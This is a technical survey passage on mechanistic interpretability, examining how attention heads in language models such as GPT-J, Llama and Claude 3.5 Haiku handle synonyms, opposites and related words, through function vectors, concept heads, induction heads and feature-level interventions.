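A head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids attending to some related words as well as repeated ones. Luger and colleagues noticed that it attended mostly between places, people and teams, often ones that didn't belong together. From "Madrid", it attended to "Messi" and not to "Modrić", although Luka Modrić played for Real Madrid and Lionel Messi didn't. From "Europe", it attended to "Zambia", the only country in the list that isn't in Europe.

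To test this, they generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and claimed that all five were in one country, when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention didn't depend on which country a city was in, this would happen about 20% of the time.

Luger and colleagues then compared the vectors behind these scores, using cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for vectors in the same direction to −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matrices turned the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average was −0.47. The similarity between a country's query and the keys of foreign cities was 0.01.

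The QK circuit therefore gave similar words lower attention scores. The foreign city received more attention because the others' scores fell, not because the head matched it with the country. Attention shares must add up to 1, so lowering some scores raises the shares of the rest.

A head at "small" that attends more to "large" than to "little" may match opposites, or it may only suppress words that are too similar to "small". Adding an unrelated word, such as "table", to the text would help distinguish these possibilities. A head that matches opposites should attend more to "large" than to "table", while a head that only suppresses similar words should have no such preference.

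Same-set suppression doesn't fully describe this head. When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples didn't involve places, and in others all the places came from the same region. They regard same-set suppression as one part of what the head does with places.

### Earlier searches for heads that track relations

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, used a single measure of attention and output to look for heads that attend to the first entity in a relation and promote the second. They studied InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, on paragraphs that came with a list of the relations between their entities, such as "pen" being used for "writing".

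A head qualified for a given case only if it gave the first entity the most attention, at least 2.2 times as much as any other token. Ren and colleagues then calculated its relation index:

$$a = \frac{q_t}{\sum_k q_k}$$

Here $q_k$ is how far the head's output raises the probability of earlier token $k$ above the average for all earlier tokens (or zero if it doesn't), and $t$ is the second entity. An index of 1 means that the second entity was the only earlier token whose probability the head raised above that average.

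Ren and colleagues found that 5 to 15 heads represented each relation and that different relations tended to share some heads. They concluded that the mapping between heads and the relations people define is many-to-many. Some sharing would happen by chance, though. Two random lists of ten heads out of 384 have 0.26 heads in common on average, so the 21 pairs of lists for seven relations would have five or six overlaps in total.

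The seven relations were part-of, compare, used-for, feature-of, hyponym-of (a more specific term), evaluate-for and conjunction. None of them is synonymy, opposition or gender. Ren and colleagues also replaced the entities with capital letters, because many entities had several tokens and their index requires a single token for each. The model therefore had to infer the relation from the rest of the sentence. A head could still score well without any information about what the original entities meant, so the method as they used it can't find heads that relate words by their meanings.

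In *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark in which each task combines two relations. For example, the model must complete "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". They traced the circuits that solve eight tasks in Vicuna-33B, a model from 2023, and found what they call relating heads, which attend from one word to a related word, such as from "fruit" to "apple".

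Ni and colleagues list synonym, antonym and same gender among the relations in their benchmark. One sample task asks whether "Steven is selfless" implies that he is altruistic. But none of the eight circuits they traced involves synonyms, opposites or gender pairs. Each circuit involves two relations. The first links a person's name to another mention of the same name, and the second concerns cities, kinds of things or uses of things. They label the first relation "GendersOfPersons", which could easily suggest that they traced how the model handles gender.

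Ni and colleagues studied three tasks in which a model had to give a country, a use or a kind. In all three, head 13 in layer 18 helped later heads attend to the right word, but different later heads retrieved the answer in each task. A model can therefore combine shared heads that guide attention, which the shared-route account predicts, with separate heads that retrieve the answers. The same may not be true of synonyms and opposites.

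### Splitting a match into parts

An attention score is a single number, so it can't show whether "small" matched "large" because both are adjectives, because both describe size or because they are opposites. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to separate such reasons. For each query $q$, they choose a key $k_+$ that matches it in some property and a key $k_-$ that doesn't, and keep everything else as similar as possible. They then calculate

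$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. Whatever the two kinds of key have in common cancels out. The rank of the remaining matrix is the number of independent directions that the head uses for the property.

They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using heads that attend to the members of a requested category in a list, such as the fruits. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), the match had rank 1, so a single direction in the queries and one in the keys captured it.

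Lee and colleagues then took a word from the requested category and a word from another category, and swapped the parts of their keys that lay in these five directions. Much of the attention moved from the first word to the second, far more than when they swapped five random directions. Some attention stayed on the first word, so the head must also use features that the method missed.

In a plot of 13 categories, male names appeared close to female names. This suggests that the heads represent both mainly as names, although a plot that reduces many dimensions to a few can make points look closer than they are. The experiment didn't test whether a male name matches a female one.

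The method could compare opposites with gender pairs. In the toy model, the words' coordinates can serve as the queries and keys, with the opposite as $k_+$ and a synonym as $k_-$. When $\Delta C$ is averaged over "large" and "small", every entry cancels except the one that pairs polarity with itself. The same calculation for "king" and "queen", with a repeat of the same word as $k_-$, leaves only the entry that pairs gender with itself. If size and gender shared a coordinate, as the shared-reversal account requires, both calculations would leave the same entry.

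Real words are less clear-cut, because "large" and "little" differ in more than polarity. The method also requires researchers to choose the property in advance. When Lee and colleagues trained small heads on more features than the heads had dimensions, the features mixed and the method no longer recovered their true ranks.

### Why attention to a related word is not enough

A head may attend to a position for information that has little to do with the word there. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same-set suppression head at "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", gave 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08.

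With the names of 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. That is well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between two countries seems to explain only part of the original attention. A search for attention between related words would have missed this example. Such a search can also produce false positives, because a head may attend to "large" due to information unrelated to size that an earlier head wrote there.

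The amount of attention is also a poor guide to its importance. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that literal induction accounts for under 2% of attention on ordinary prose, and that some attention goes to positions whose content the model doesn't need. In the paper's tests, matching by meaning worked only over a limited range. When a question described an item using none of the original passage's content words, models answered correctly at least nine times in ten if the passage was 1,000 tokens back, but almost never at 32,000 tokens.

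A head that reliably attends from "small" to "large" because of their meanings may still only copy "large" or the word after it. A head that only copies can help when both words are already in the text, as in a list of opposites, but not with a prompt like "The opposite of small is", which doesn't contain "large".

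## What happens when heads are removed or transplanted

Removing a head can show whether a model's answer depends on it, which weights and attention patterns can't. The earlier ablations of antonym heads used only lists of opposites. Later studies have intervened on heads in prompts for opposites, synonyms and several other relations, but not gender pairs.

### How to find function-vector heads

During in-context learning, a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might list ten pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and end with "small". The word "opposite" never appears, so the model has to work out the relation from the pairs. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry information about the relation to the end of the prompt.

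To check that the residual stream carried information about the task, they first averaged it at the last token over many antonym prompts. They then added the average to a prompt with a single word and no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, this made the model produce the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

To trace the effect to particular heads, they used activation patching:

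1. Run the model on 100 prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make new prompts and shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The pairs no longer show the relation, so the model is less likely to give the right answer.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
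4. Repeat this for every head and every task, and average the results.

The rise in probability on a single prompt is the causal indirect effect:

$$\text{CIE}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^t$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$. If "large" has a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.12 after the replacement, the effect is 0.07. The average indirect effect is then

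$$\text{AIE}(a) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde{P}_t|}\sum_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t}\text{CIE}(a \mid \tilde{p})$$

where $T$ is the set of tasks and $\tilde{P}_t$ is the set of shuffled prompts for task $t$. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each, and kept the ten heads with the highest averages out of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

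$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A}\bar{a}^t$$

The set of heads $A$ is the same for every task, and only the averages change.

At the end of the prompt, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "short". Averaging over 100 prompts also removes most of what is specific to any one word. A function vector therefore mainly contains information about the relation, and the model must get the meaning of "small" from elsewhere.

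### The antonym vector works, the synonym vector barely does

Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to GPT-J's residual stream at layer 9, again with a prompt of a single word and no examples. The model gave the right opposite for 48.2% of the words it could handle when given ten examples.

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Adding it raised the share of continuations containing the opposite from 0.3% to 67.7% after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and from 2.4% to 52.7% after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". The vector can therefore switch the answer to an opposite even when the sentence calls for a synonym, as the shared-route account predicts. But Todd and colleagues measured only how often the opposite appeared, so it isn't clear how reliably GPT-J would have given a synonym without the vector.

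They also tested whether the vector just makes certain words more likely. When they converted it directly into word scores, the top five words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but aren't the answers to most antonym prompts. A new vector built to match the scores of the top 100 words produced the right opposite only 4.8% of the time. Matching the scores of the whole vocabulary raised this to 39.6%, compared with 48.2% for the original vector.

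Function vectors had almost no effect when Todd and colleagues added them in the last layers. This suggests that the vector triggers a computation in later layers that turns "small" into "large". This computation could involve MLPs, heads that write opposites, or both.

A fixed shift between word vectors could not do the same job. If adding a vector $v$ turned "small" into "large" and "large" into "small", then

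$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would have to be zero. The antonym vector works in both directions, so its effect must depend on the word the model is processing.

The same argument applies to swapping gender in both directions. It doesn't apply to asking only for a word's female counterpart, because a fixed shift from male to female could turn "man" into "woman" and "king" into "queen". A test of the shared-reversal account should therefore include prompts that go from "queen" to "king" as well as from "king" to "queen". If the prompts go in only one direction, the model may answer them without reversing anything.

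The synonym vector had little effect in GPT-J, even though the model did well enough on synonyms with ten examples to qualify for the test. Different heads may carry the signal for synonyms, as the separate-heads account would predict. The scoring may also have understated the effect because, as in Elhelo and Geva's test, it gave no credit for good synonyms other than the expected one. The vectors for lowercasing a word's first letter and for matching athletes to their sports had little effect either, so the problem isn't specific to synonyms.

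### Why one list of heads for many tasks proves little

The ten heads in GPT-J help with far more than word meanings. On six tasks (antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals), function vectors raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% when prompts contained no examples. On 34 other tasks, average accuracy with the vectors was 46.1%. Todd and colleagues also report that these heads strongly affect many individual tasks.

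Todd and colleagues chose one set of ten heads and used it to build the vector for every task, so the fact that the vectors for opposites and synonyms come from the same heads is not evidence that the two share a mechanism.

Averaging across tasks also hides specialised heads. Suppose one head raises the probability of the right answer by 0.18 for antonyms and has no effect on the other 17 tasks. Its average indirect effect is 0.01, the same as a head that adds 0.01 on every task. A head that adds 0.10 for synonyms alone would average less than 0.006 and might not make the list. If GPT-J has heads like that, leaving them out could explain why its synonym vector is so weak.

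Ranking the heads separately for each relation would avoid this problem. Even then, an overlap between the antonym and synonym lists would mean little without a third list for comparison, such as country to capital. If the same heads ranked highest on all three, the simplest explanation would be that they carry information about whatever task the examples show. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the same kind of score, averaged over 37 tasks, and argue that, for learning from examples, function-vector heads matter more than heads that copy single tokens.

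The same ten heads produce one vector that triggers opposites and another that triggers French translations, so sharing these heads doesn't mean sharing an operation. The results fit what the shared-route account says about the relation signal, but they can be explained just as well by these heads having a general role in in-context learning. Todd and colleagues didn't look for the heads that carry the meaning of "small", so the rest of the account remains untested in GPT-J.

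### Heads that represent a relation in any format

If a head represents the relation "opposite", its output should be much the same whether the examples are in English or French, and whether the prompt is open-ended or multiple choice. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, using antonyms, categories (such as "table" to "furniture"), translation and two more abstract relations, "previous" and "next". *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) added two Qwen 2.5 models and used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals.

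Both papers use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. In the 2026 paper, there were 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats, or 1,050 in total. For each head, the researchers recorded the output at the last token of every prompt and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs. They then made a second table, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that showed the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

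$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a) = \rho(\text{similarity of outputs},\ \text{same relation})$$

A head scores well if its outputs for an English and a French antonym prompt are more alike than its outputs for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt. A concept vector is the sum of the best-scoring heads' outputs.

In the 2025 paper, concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from multiple-choice prompts, by contrast, clustered together whether the prompts were about antonyms or categories. Opiełka and colleagues also found that the concept vector sometimes represented the right relation when the model's answer was wrong, so a head can carry information about the relation that doesn't determine the answer.

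To test whether patching had missed the concept heads because it used only English, open-ended prompts, the researchers ranked the heads for antonyms using English prompts alone, then again with French and multiple-choice prompts included. The two lists of the top 100 heads had 89 in common. Comparing relations would require a separate ranking for each one. The paper has such a ranking for antonyms, but no synonym task to compare it with.

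#### The strongest heads of each type are different

In the 2026 paper, the five heads with the largest average indirect effects and the five with the highest similarity scores did not overlap in any of the four models. The top 100 of each type overlapped more than chance would predict, sharing 28 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 6 in Llama 3.1 70B, 39 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 13 in Qwen 2.5 72B. Two random lists of 100 would share about ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, and about two in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120.

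Opiełka and colleagues also copied head outputs between formats, for example from open-ended English prompts into multiple-choice ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, this again identified some of the function-vector heads but none of the top five concept heads.

To see what the two kinds of vector do, the researchers mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations in one prompt. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate it into French and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added an antonym vector, and the table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

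| Prompts that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector carried both the relation and the format of its source, while the concept vector mostly carried the relation. But concept vectors had very little effect without examples in the prompt. They seem to strengthen a relation that is already present, whereas function vectors can introduce one.

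The two antonym vectors therefore contain a relation signal, as the shared-route account requires. The paper shows its synonym results in plots and gives no breakdown like the one for "salty".

#### Similarity scores can miss the difference between synonyms and opposites

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts in the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven relations. A similarity of 0.90 between the antonym and synonym vectors would therefore not be evidence of a shared mechanism, because vectors for plurals and translations are about as similar. Concept vectors compared in the same way had an average similarity of 0.55.

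A concept head gets a high score for separating relations, but it may not distinguish synonyms from opposites. The 1,050 prompts make 550,725 pairs, and only 22,500 of these (about 4%) compare an antonym prompt with a synonym prompt. A head that produced identical outputs for both could still get a high score by separating them from plurals, translations and the other relations. The overall score therefore can't rule out the relatedness account for these heads. Opiełka and colleagues also acknowledge that looking for heads that represent all the relations at once may miss heads that specialise in one.

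The word lists are another limitation. The researchers took their antonyms and synonyms from Todd and colleagues' datasets, and one sample prompt pairs "classify" with "disorganize". As with Diera and Scherp's pairs, results from these lists may not apply to gradable opposites.

The results for concept heads therefore fit the shared-route account, but a general role in in-context learning would also explain them. A head that detects whatever relation the examples share would produce different outputs for antonyms and plurals, and similar outputs for antonyms in English and French.

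#### Concept heads do affect some answers

*Causality ≠ Invariance* concludes that concept heads don't appear to drive answers in its tasks. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues complicate this conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (September 2026), which mainly compares attention heads with human brain recordings. They gave 17 models a task about abstract patterns. For example, after "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", the next word should be "risk". They scored the heads on this task, removed them starting with the highest-scoring, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads.

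Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing concept heads was worse than random removal in all 17 models, by up to 20.7 points. The concept heads therefore matter to some extent, even though patching them individually has little effect. This may be because a model can compensate for losing one head but not many. The damage was greatest when Pinier and colleagues removed 12.5% of all heads by function-vector score, or 19.5% by concept score, so these are large interventions.

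The task has nothing to do with the meanings of "hat" and "risk", so the study doesn't favour any of the four accounts. It supports the view that function-vector heads have a general role in in-context learning, but the researchers re-ranked the heads for this task, and the top-ranked heads may not be the ones that matter most for antonyms.

### How a model copies a whole word

Function-vector heads and concept heads can set which relation a model uses, but the meaning of "small" also has to reach the end of the prompt. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that seem to carry it there. They studied four models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

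Their method relies on words that take up several tokens. A model may split "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". A literal induction head copies one of these tokens at a time. What Feucht and colleagues call a concept induction head copies information about the whole word at once. (These heads are not the same as the concept heads that Opiełka and colleagues found, which represent relations.)

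To find them, the researchers wrote a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens and added "w". Because "waxwing" had appeared earlier, "ax" was the likely next token. In a corrupted version of the prompt, they replaced everything in the first half, so there was no "waxwing" to copy.

They then took a head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. If the head had carried only the next token, it would have supplied "w", which the prompt already contains. If it made "ax" more likely, it must have carried information about more of the word. A head's concept-copying score is

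$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, with the head's output}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big)$$

where $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other expressions that span several tokens, and $c_2$ is the second token of each. For comparison, Feucht and colleagues calculated a token-copying score with random tokens in place of "waxwing", and measured the effect on the first token.

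The two scores were unrelated in Llama 3 8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. The two types of head also attended to different tokens. When the next word was "windowpane", split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B attended to "window", the token they were about to copy. Concept induction heads attended to "ane", the last token, where the model could have combined the meaning of all three.

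### What breaks when concept induction heads are missing

Feucht and colleagues tested these heads with pairs of lists. A prompt might give ten French words and then their English translations, stopping just before the tenth translation. In other prompts, the second list contained synonyms or antonyms of the first list's words, the same words in capital letters, or an exact copy. One version of the copying task used random tokens instead of words. The researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of each type by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text.

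| Task in Llama 2 7B | Without concept induction heads | Without token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying English words or changing capitals | Little change | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |

A model can copy English words either literally or by meaning, so removing the heads for one route does little harm. It can copy random tokens only literally, while translation, synonyms and antonyms depend on meaning. With 32 of its token-copying heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it should have copied, keeping most of the meaning.

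Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave broadly similar results, although removing concept induction heads from OLMo also made it worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, removing token-copying heads also made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

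This is better evidence for shared heads than the function-vector results, because one ablation damaged both synonyms and antonyms while leaving other tasks intact. A general role in in-context learning doesn't explain this well, because the model could still infer from examples that it should write words in capital letters. The simplest explanation is that synonyms and antonyms both require the meaning of the first word and that these heads carry it, as in the shared-route account.

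The separate-heads account is still possible, though, because Feucht and colleagues ablated heads in groups, with 80 or more heads at the larger settings. Some heads in a group could serve only synonyms and others only antonyms, and removing the whole group would damage both. Ablating heads individually and comparing the damage to the two relations would help to distinguish shared heads from separate ones.

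It is also unclear how much the result applies to "small" and "large", or to "king" and "queen", because these are short, common words that are usually single tokens. When Feucht and colleagues repeated the experiment with single-token French words, removing concept induction heads harmed translation less, and they suggest that token-copying heads can help with such words. Synonyms are harder to assess than antonyms here, because Llama 2 7B's accuracy on them was low before any ablation.

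The relatedness account could also explain the ablation results. A head that passes on a vague mixture of words related to "small" would help the model produce both "little" and "large", so removing it would hurt performance on both synonyms and opposites.

### Transplanting a word's meaning

To find out what information concept induction heads carry, Feucht and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they copied the outputs of about 80 heads.

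Copying the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the language instead, so the model tended to translate the German prompt's original word into English. Partly different heads therefore carried the word's meaning and the instruction about what to do with it, as the shared-route account requires. A head that passed on only a vague mixture of related words would be unlikely to produce such specific results.

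Concept-copying heads and function-vector heads aren't completely separate. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score, by a large margin, so at least one head seems to have both roles. The language transplant also depended on the languages involved. Function-vector outputs from the Spanish-to-Italian prompts did not make the Japanese-to-Chinese prompts produce Italian.

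Feucht and colleagues transplanted head outputs only between translation prompts. Translation is closer to synonymy than to opposition, because the answer keeps the meaning of the original word. If the same heads carry "small" for every relation, their outputs should work equally well when moved from a synonym prompt to an antonym prompt.

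## What selects the relation: features for "opposite" and "synonym"

Instead of transplanting a word's meaning, researchers at Anthropic kept the word and changed the relation in a March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked with features rather than the outputs of whole heads. They gave the model the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese, and it answered with the word for "large" or "big" in each language.

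### Separate features for the word, the operation and the language

For each prompt, the researchers built an attribution graph, which is a map of the features active on that prompt and how strongly each one influences later features and the answer. The three graphs had much the same structure. Early features at the token "small" represented it as a word for size. At the last token, features in the first few layers tracked the language of the prompt, and a group of antonym features in the middle layers became active just before the model gave the opposite of a recent adjective. Later features promoted "large" in the language of the prompt.

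The groups that the researchers considered multilingual contained 27 features. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed the weaker influences.

They then replaced one group of features at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Where the features are | What the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym features replaced with synonym features | Last token, middle layers | A synonym of "small" |
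| Word: features for size replaced with features for heat | The token "small", early layers | The opposite of "hot" |
| Language: features for one language replaced with those for another | Last token, first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

In the first two experiments, the replacement features came from English prompts, but the model still answered the French and Chinese prompts in French and Chinese. The model therefore represents the operation separately from both the word and the language.

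*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports shared representations across languages in other models, although the researchers changed the output language through features in the final layers. The Anthropic study also made a broader claim about shared features, based on how many active features a paragraph shares with its translation. Jermyn and Gurnee later found in *Features & In-context learning* that this measure rises with text length, so activations unrelated to meaning may be inflating it. The three replacement experiments don't rely on that measure.

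### Swapping "opposite" for "synonym"

The first of these experiments is close to the test needed to check the shared-route account, which is to put the relation signal from a synonym prompt into a prompt for an opposite. The researchers took the synonym features from the prompt 'A synonym of "small" is "', where they appear at the same depth as the antonym features. After the swap, the features for predicting "large" became less active and the answer changed to a synonym, as the account predicts.

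However, the swap changed the answer only when the synonym features were about four times as active as on a real synonym prompt, and the researchers used a factor of six for their main results. The features can steer the model, but at normal strength they are probably only part of the relation signal. They may overlap with function vectors, which also carry such a signal, and the researchers suggest thinking of the two groups of features as function vectors.

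The synonym features are not the antonym features with the sign reversed, so suppressing "opposite" is not the same as asking for a synonym. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the model's activations. If the features were reversed, their inner products would be strongly negative. Instead, every inner product between a synonym encoder and an antonym encoder was positive, and the lowest between their decoders was only slightly negative.

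It also matters whether a feature represents the operation or just the word "opposite". Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of model features, has a feature from Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "antonyms, opposites". Another automatic description of it is that it detects the word "opposite", even when the word is split across tokens. A feature like that could be active on "opposite" without affecting the answer. The features in the Anthropic experiment are better candidates for the operation, because they are active where the model has to answer, and replacing them changes its answer.

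The model also has to carry the relation to the end of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Yang and colleagues list five heads that write descriptions of the task for the prompt "The antonym of push is" and four for "A synonym for artistic is". Only head 20 in layer 17 is on both lists. Two of the five heads for the antonym prompt promoted words for "opposite" or "reverse" in English and in other languages, such as Russian and Vietnamese. This fits the language-independent features in Claude.

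The heads for synonyms were less precise. Head 9 in layer 28 promoted both "similar" and "different" on the synonym prompt. The lists suggest that the two relation signals come from partly different sets of heads, but with only one example of each relation, they can't show how much the sets overlap in general.

The swap in Claude also doesn't show which heads carry "small". The shared-route account requires these heads to stay the same when the relation changes, but this kind of attribution graph can't test that, because it records the influence that passes through attention while treating the attention patterns as fixed. The researchers noted that the antonym features seemed to affect "large" by changing where heads attend, which their graph couldn't capture.

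### How "opposite" features change attention

Kamath and colleagues returned to the French prompt, 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', in July 2025. Their method, QK attribution, splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, as in the earlier example of "gleam" and "dream". Writing the residual stream at each position as a sum of a sparse autoencoder's features, then multiplying out the two sums, gives

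$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\left(v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the position that attends (the query), $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the position it may attend to (the key), and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. The error terms cover whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

Suppose an "opposite" feature has an activation of 2 at the last token and an "adjective" feature has an activation of 3 at "petit". If the term in brackets is 0.5 for this pair, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Attention shares are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so if "petit" has a score of 3 and ten other tokens have a score of 0, "petit" gets about 67% of the attention. Without the "opposite" feature, its score is also 0 and its share falls to 9%. The relation can therefore determine how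 much attention a head gives the word.

To find the heads worth examining, Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another. They call this the head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^\top W_O W_V\,v_s\right)\,A_h$$

Here $s$ is the source feature, such as "small" at "petit", and $t$ is the target feature, such as "large" at the last token. $W_O$ and $W_V$ belong to head $h$, and $A_h$ is the share of the last token's attention in that head that goes to "petit". A head gets a high loading only if it attends to "petit" and its OV circuit writes a vector that points towards "large".

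Kamath and colleagues report that "small" influenced "large" through a limited set of heads. They found two notable kinds of interaction in these heads' attention scores and concluded that the model mixes at least two mechanisms. The interacting features included "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side.

The Anthropic researchers had earlier suspected that Claude contains opposite heads, which reverse the meaning of their input. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* identifies similar heads in smaller models from the heads' weights. A high loading isn't enough to confirm that Claude has opposite heads, because a head that passes on only the category could also have a high loading.

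When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to predict "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself and related words such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

If the heads passed on only the category, they would promote "petit" and "grand" about equally, and weakening them should barely change the balance between the two. The balance shifted towards "petit", so the affected heads together must promote "grand" more than "petit". The relatedness account therefore doesn't fit this group of heads, unless later components changed the balance in response.

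The new answers were also worse synonyms than those from the swap. "Petit" repeats the word in the prompt, and "peu" (little, in the sense of not much) and "faible" (weak or low) are only loose synonyms of it. This fits the evidence that the synonym features aren't reversed antonym features. Without the signal for "opposite", the model seems to default to the word in the prompt and words close to it in meaning.

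### Which heads supply the synonyms?

Inhibiting a query feature makes the selected heads attend less to "petit", so they carry less of its meaning to the last token. Yet the model still answered with "petit" and words close to it. Other heads, which the intervention left active, may have supplied that meaning.

Another of Kamath and colleagues' experiments makes this more plausible. To stop Claude from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text, they had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a word, later heads compensate by attending to it.

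The separate-heads account easily explains the French result. One set of heads attends to "petit" and writes "grand" when the last token contains "opposite" features. Another set copies "petit" or writes similar words. Inhibiting the "opposite" features turns off the first set, so the second set's output determines the answer.

The shared-route account is also possible. The "adjective" features could keep some attention on "petit" in the same heads, and a change in the relation signal could then alter what later layers do with the word. But in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers changed features only inside the QK circuits of the selected heads. If they did the same here, the "opposite" features were still available to the MLPs at the last token. It would then be hard to explain why the answer changed if the heads deliver "petit" and only an MLP uses the relation signal, as one version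 of the account holds.

To decide between the shared-route and separate-heads accounts, researchers could measure which heads carry the word before and after the antonym-to-synonym swap. They would calculate the head loadings from "small" to "large" before the swap, then from "small" to the new answer after it. High loadings on the same heads both times would support the shared-route account, while high loadings on different heads would support the separate-heads account.

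*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) suggests a further test in its study of features that prompt a model to rhyme. To test whether these features work through attention, the researchers recorded attention patterns with the features at normal strength and with them strongly suppressed. They then left the features alone and altered only two attention probabilities in each of five heads. Rhyming accuracy fell far below the original 100% but stayed 20 to 30% higher than when they suppressed the features directly, so attention accounted for much of the effect but not all of it.

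The same method could work for synonyms and opposites. Researchers would record how the synonym features change attention, then impose only those changes on a prompt for an opposite. If the answer became a synonym, the relation would be selected mainly by which heads attend to "small". If the answer stayed "large", the synonym features must act mostly on the processing that follows, after attention has moved information about "small".

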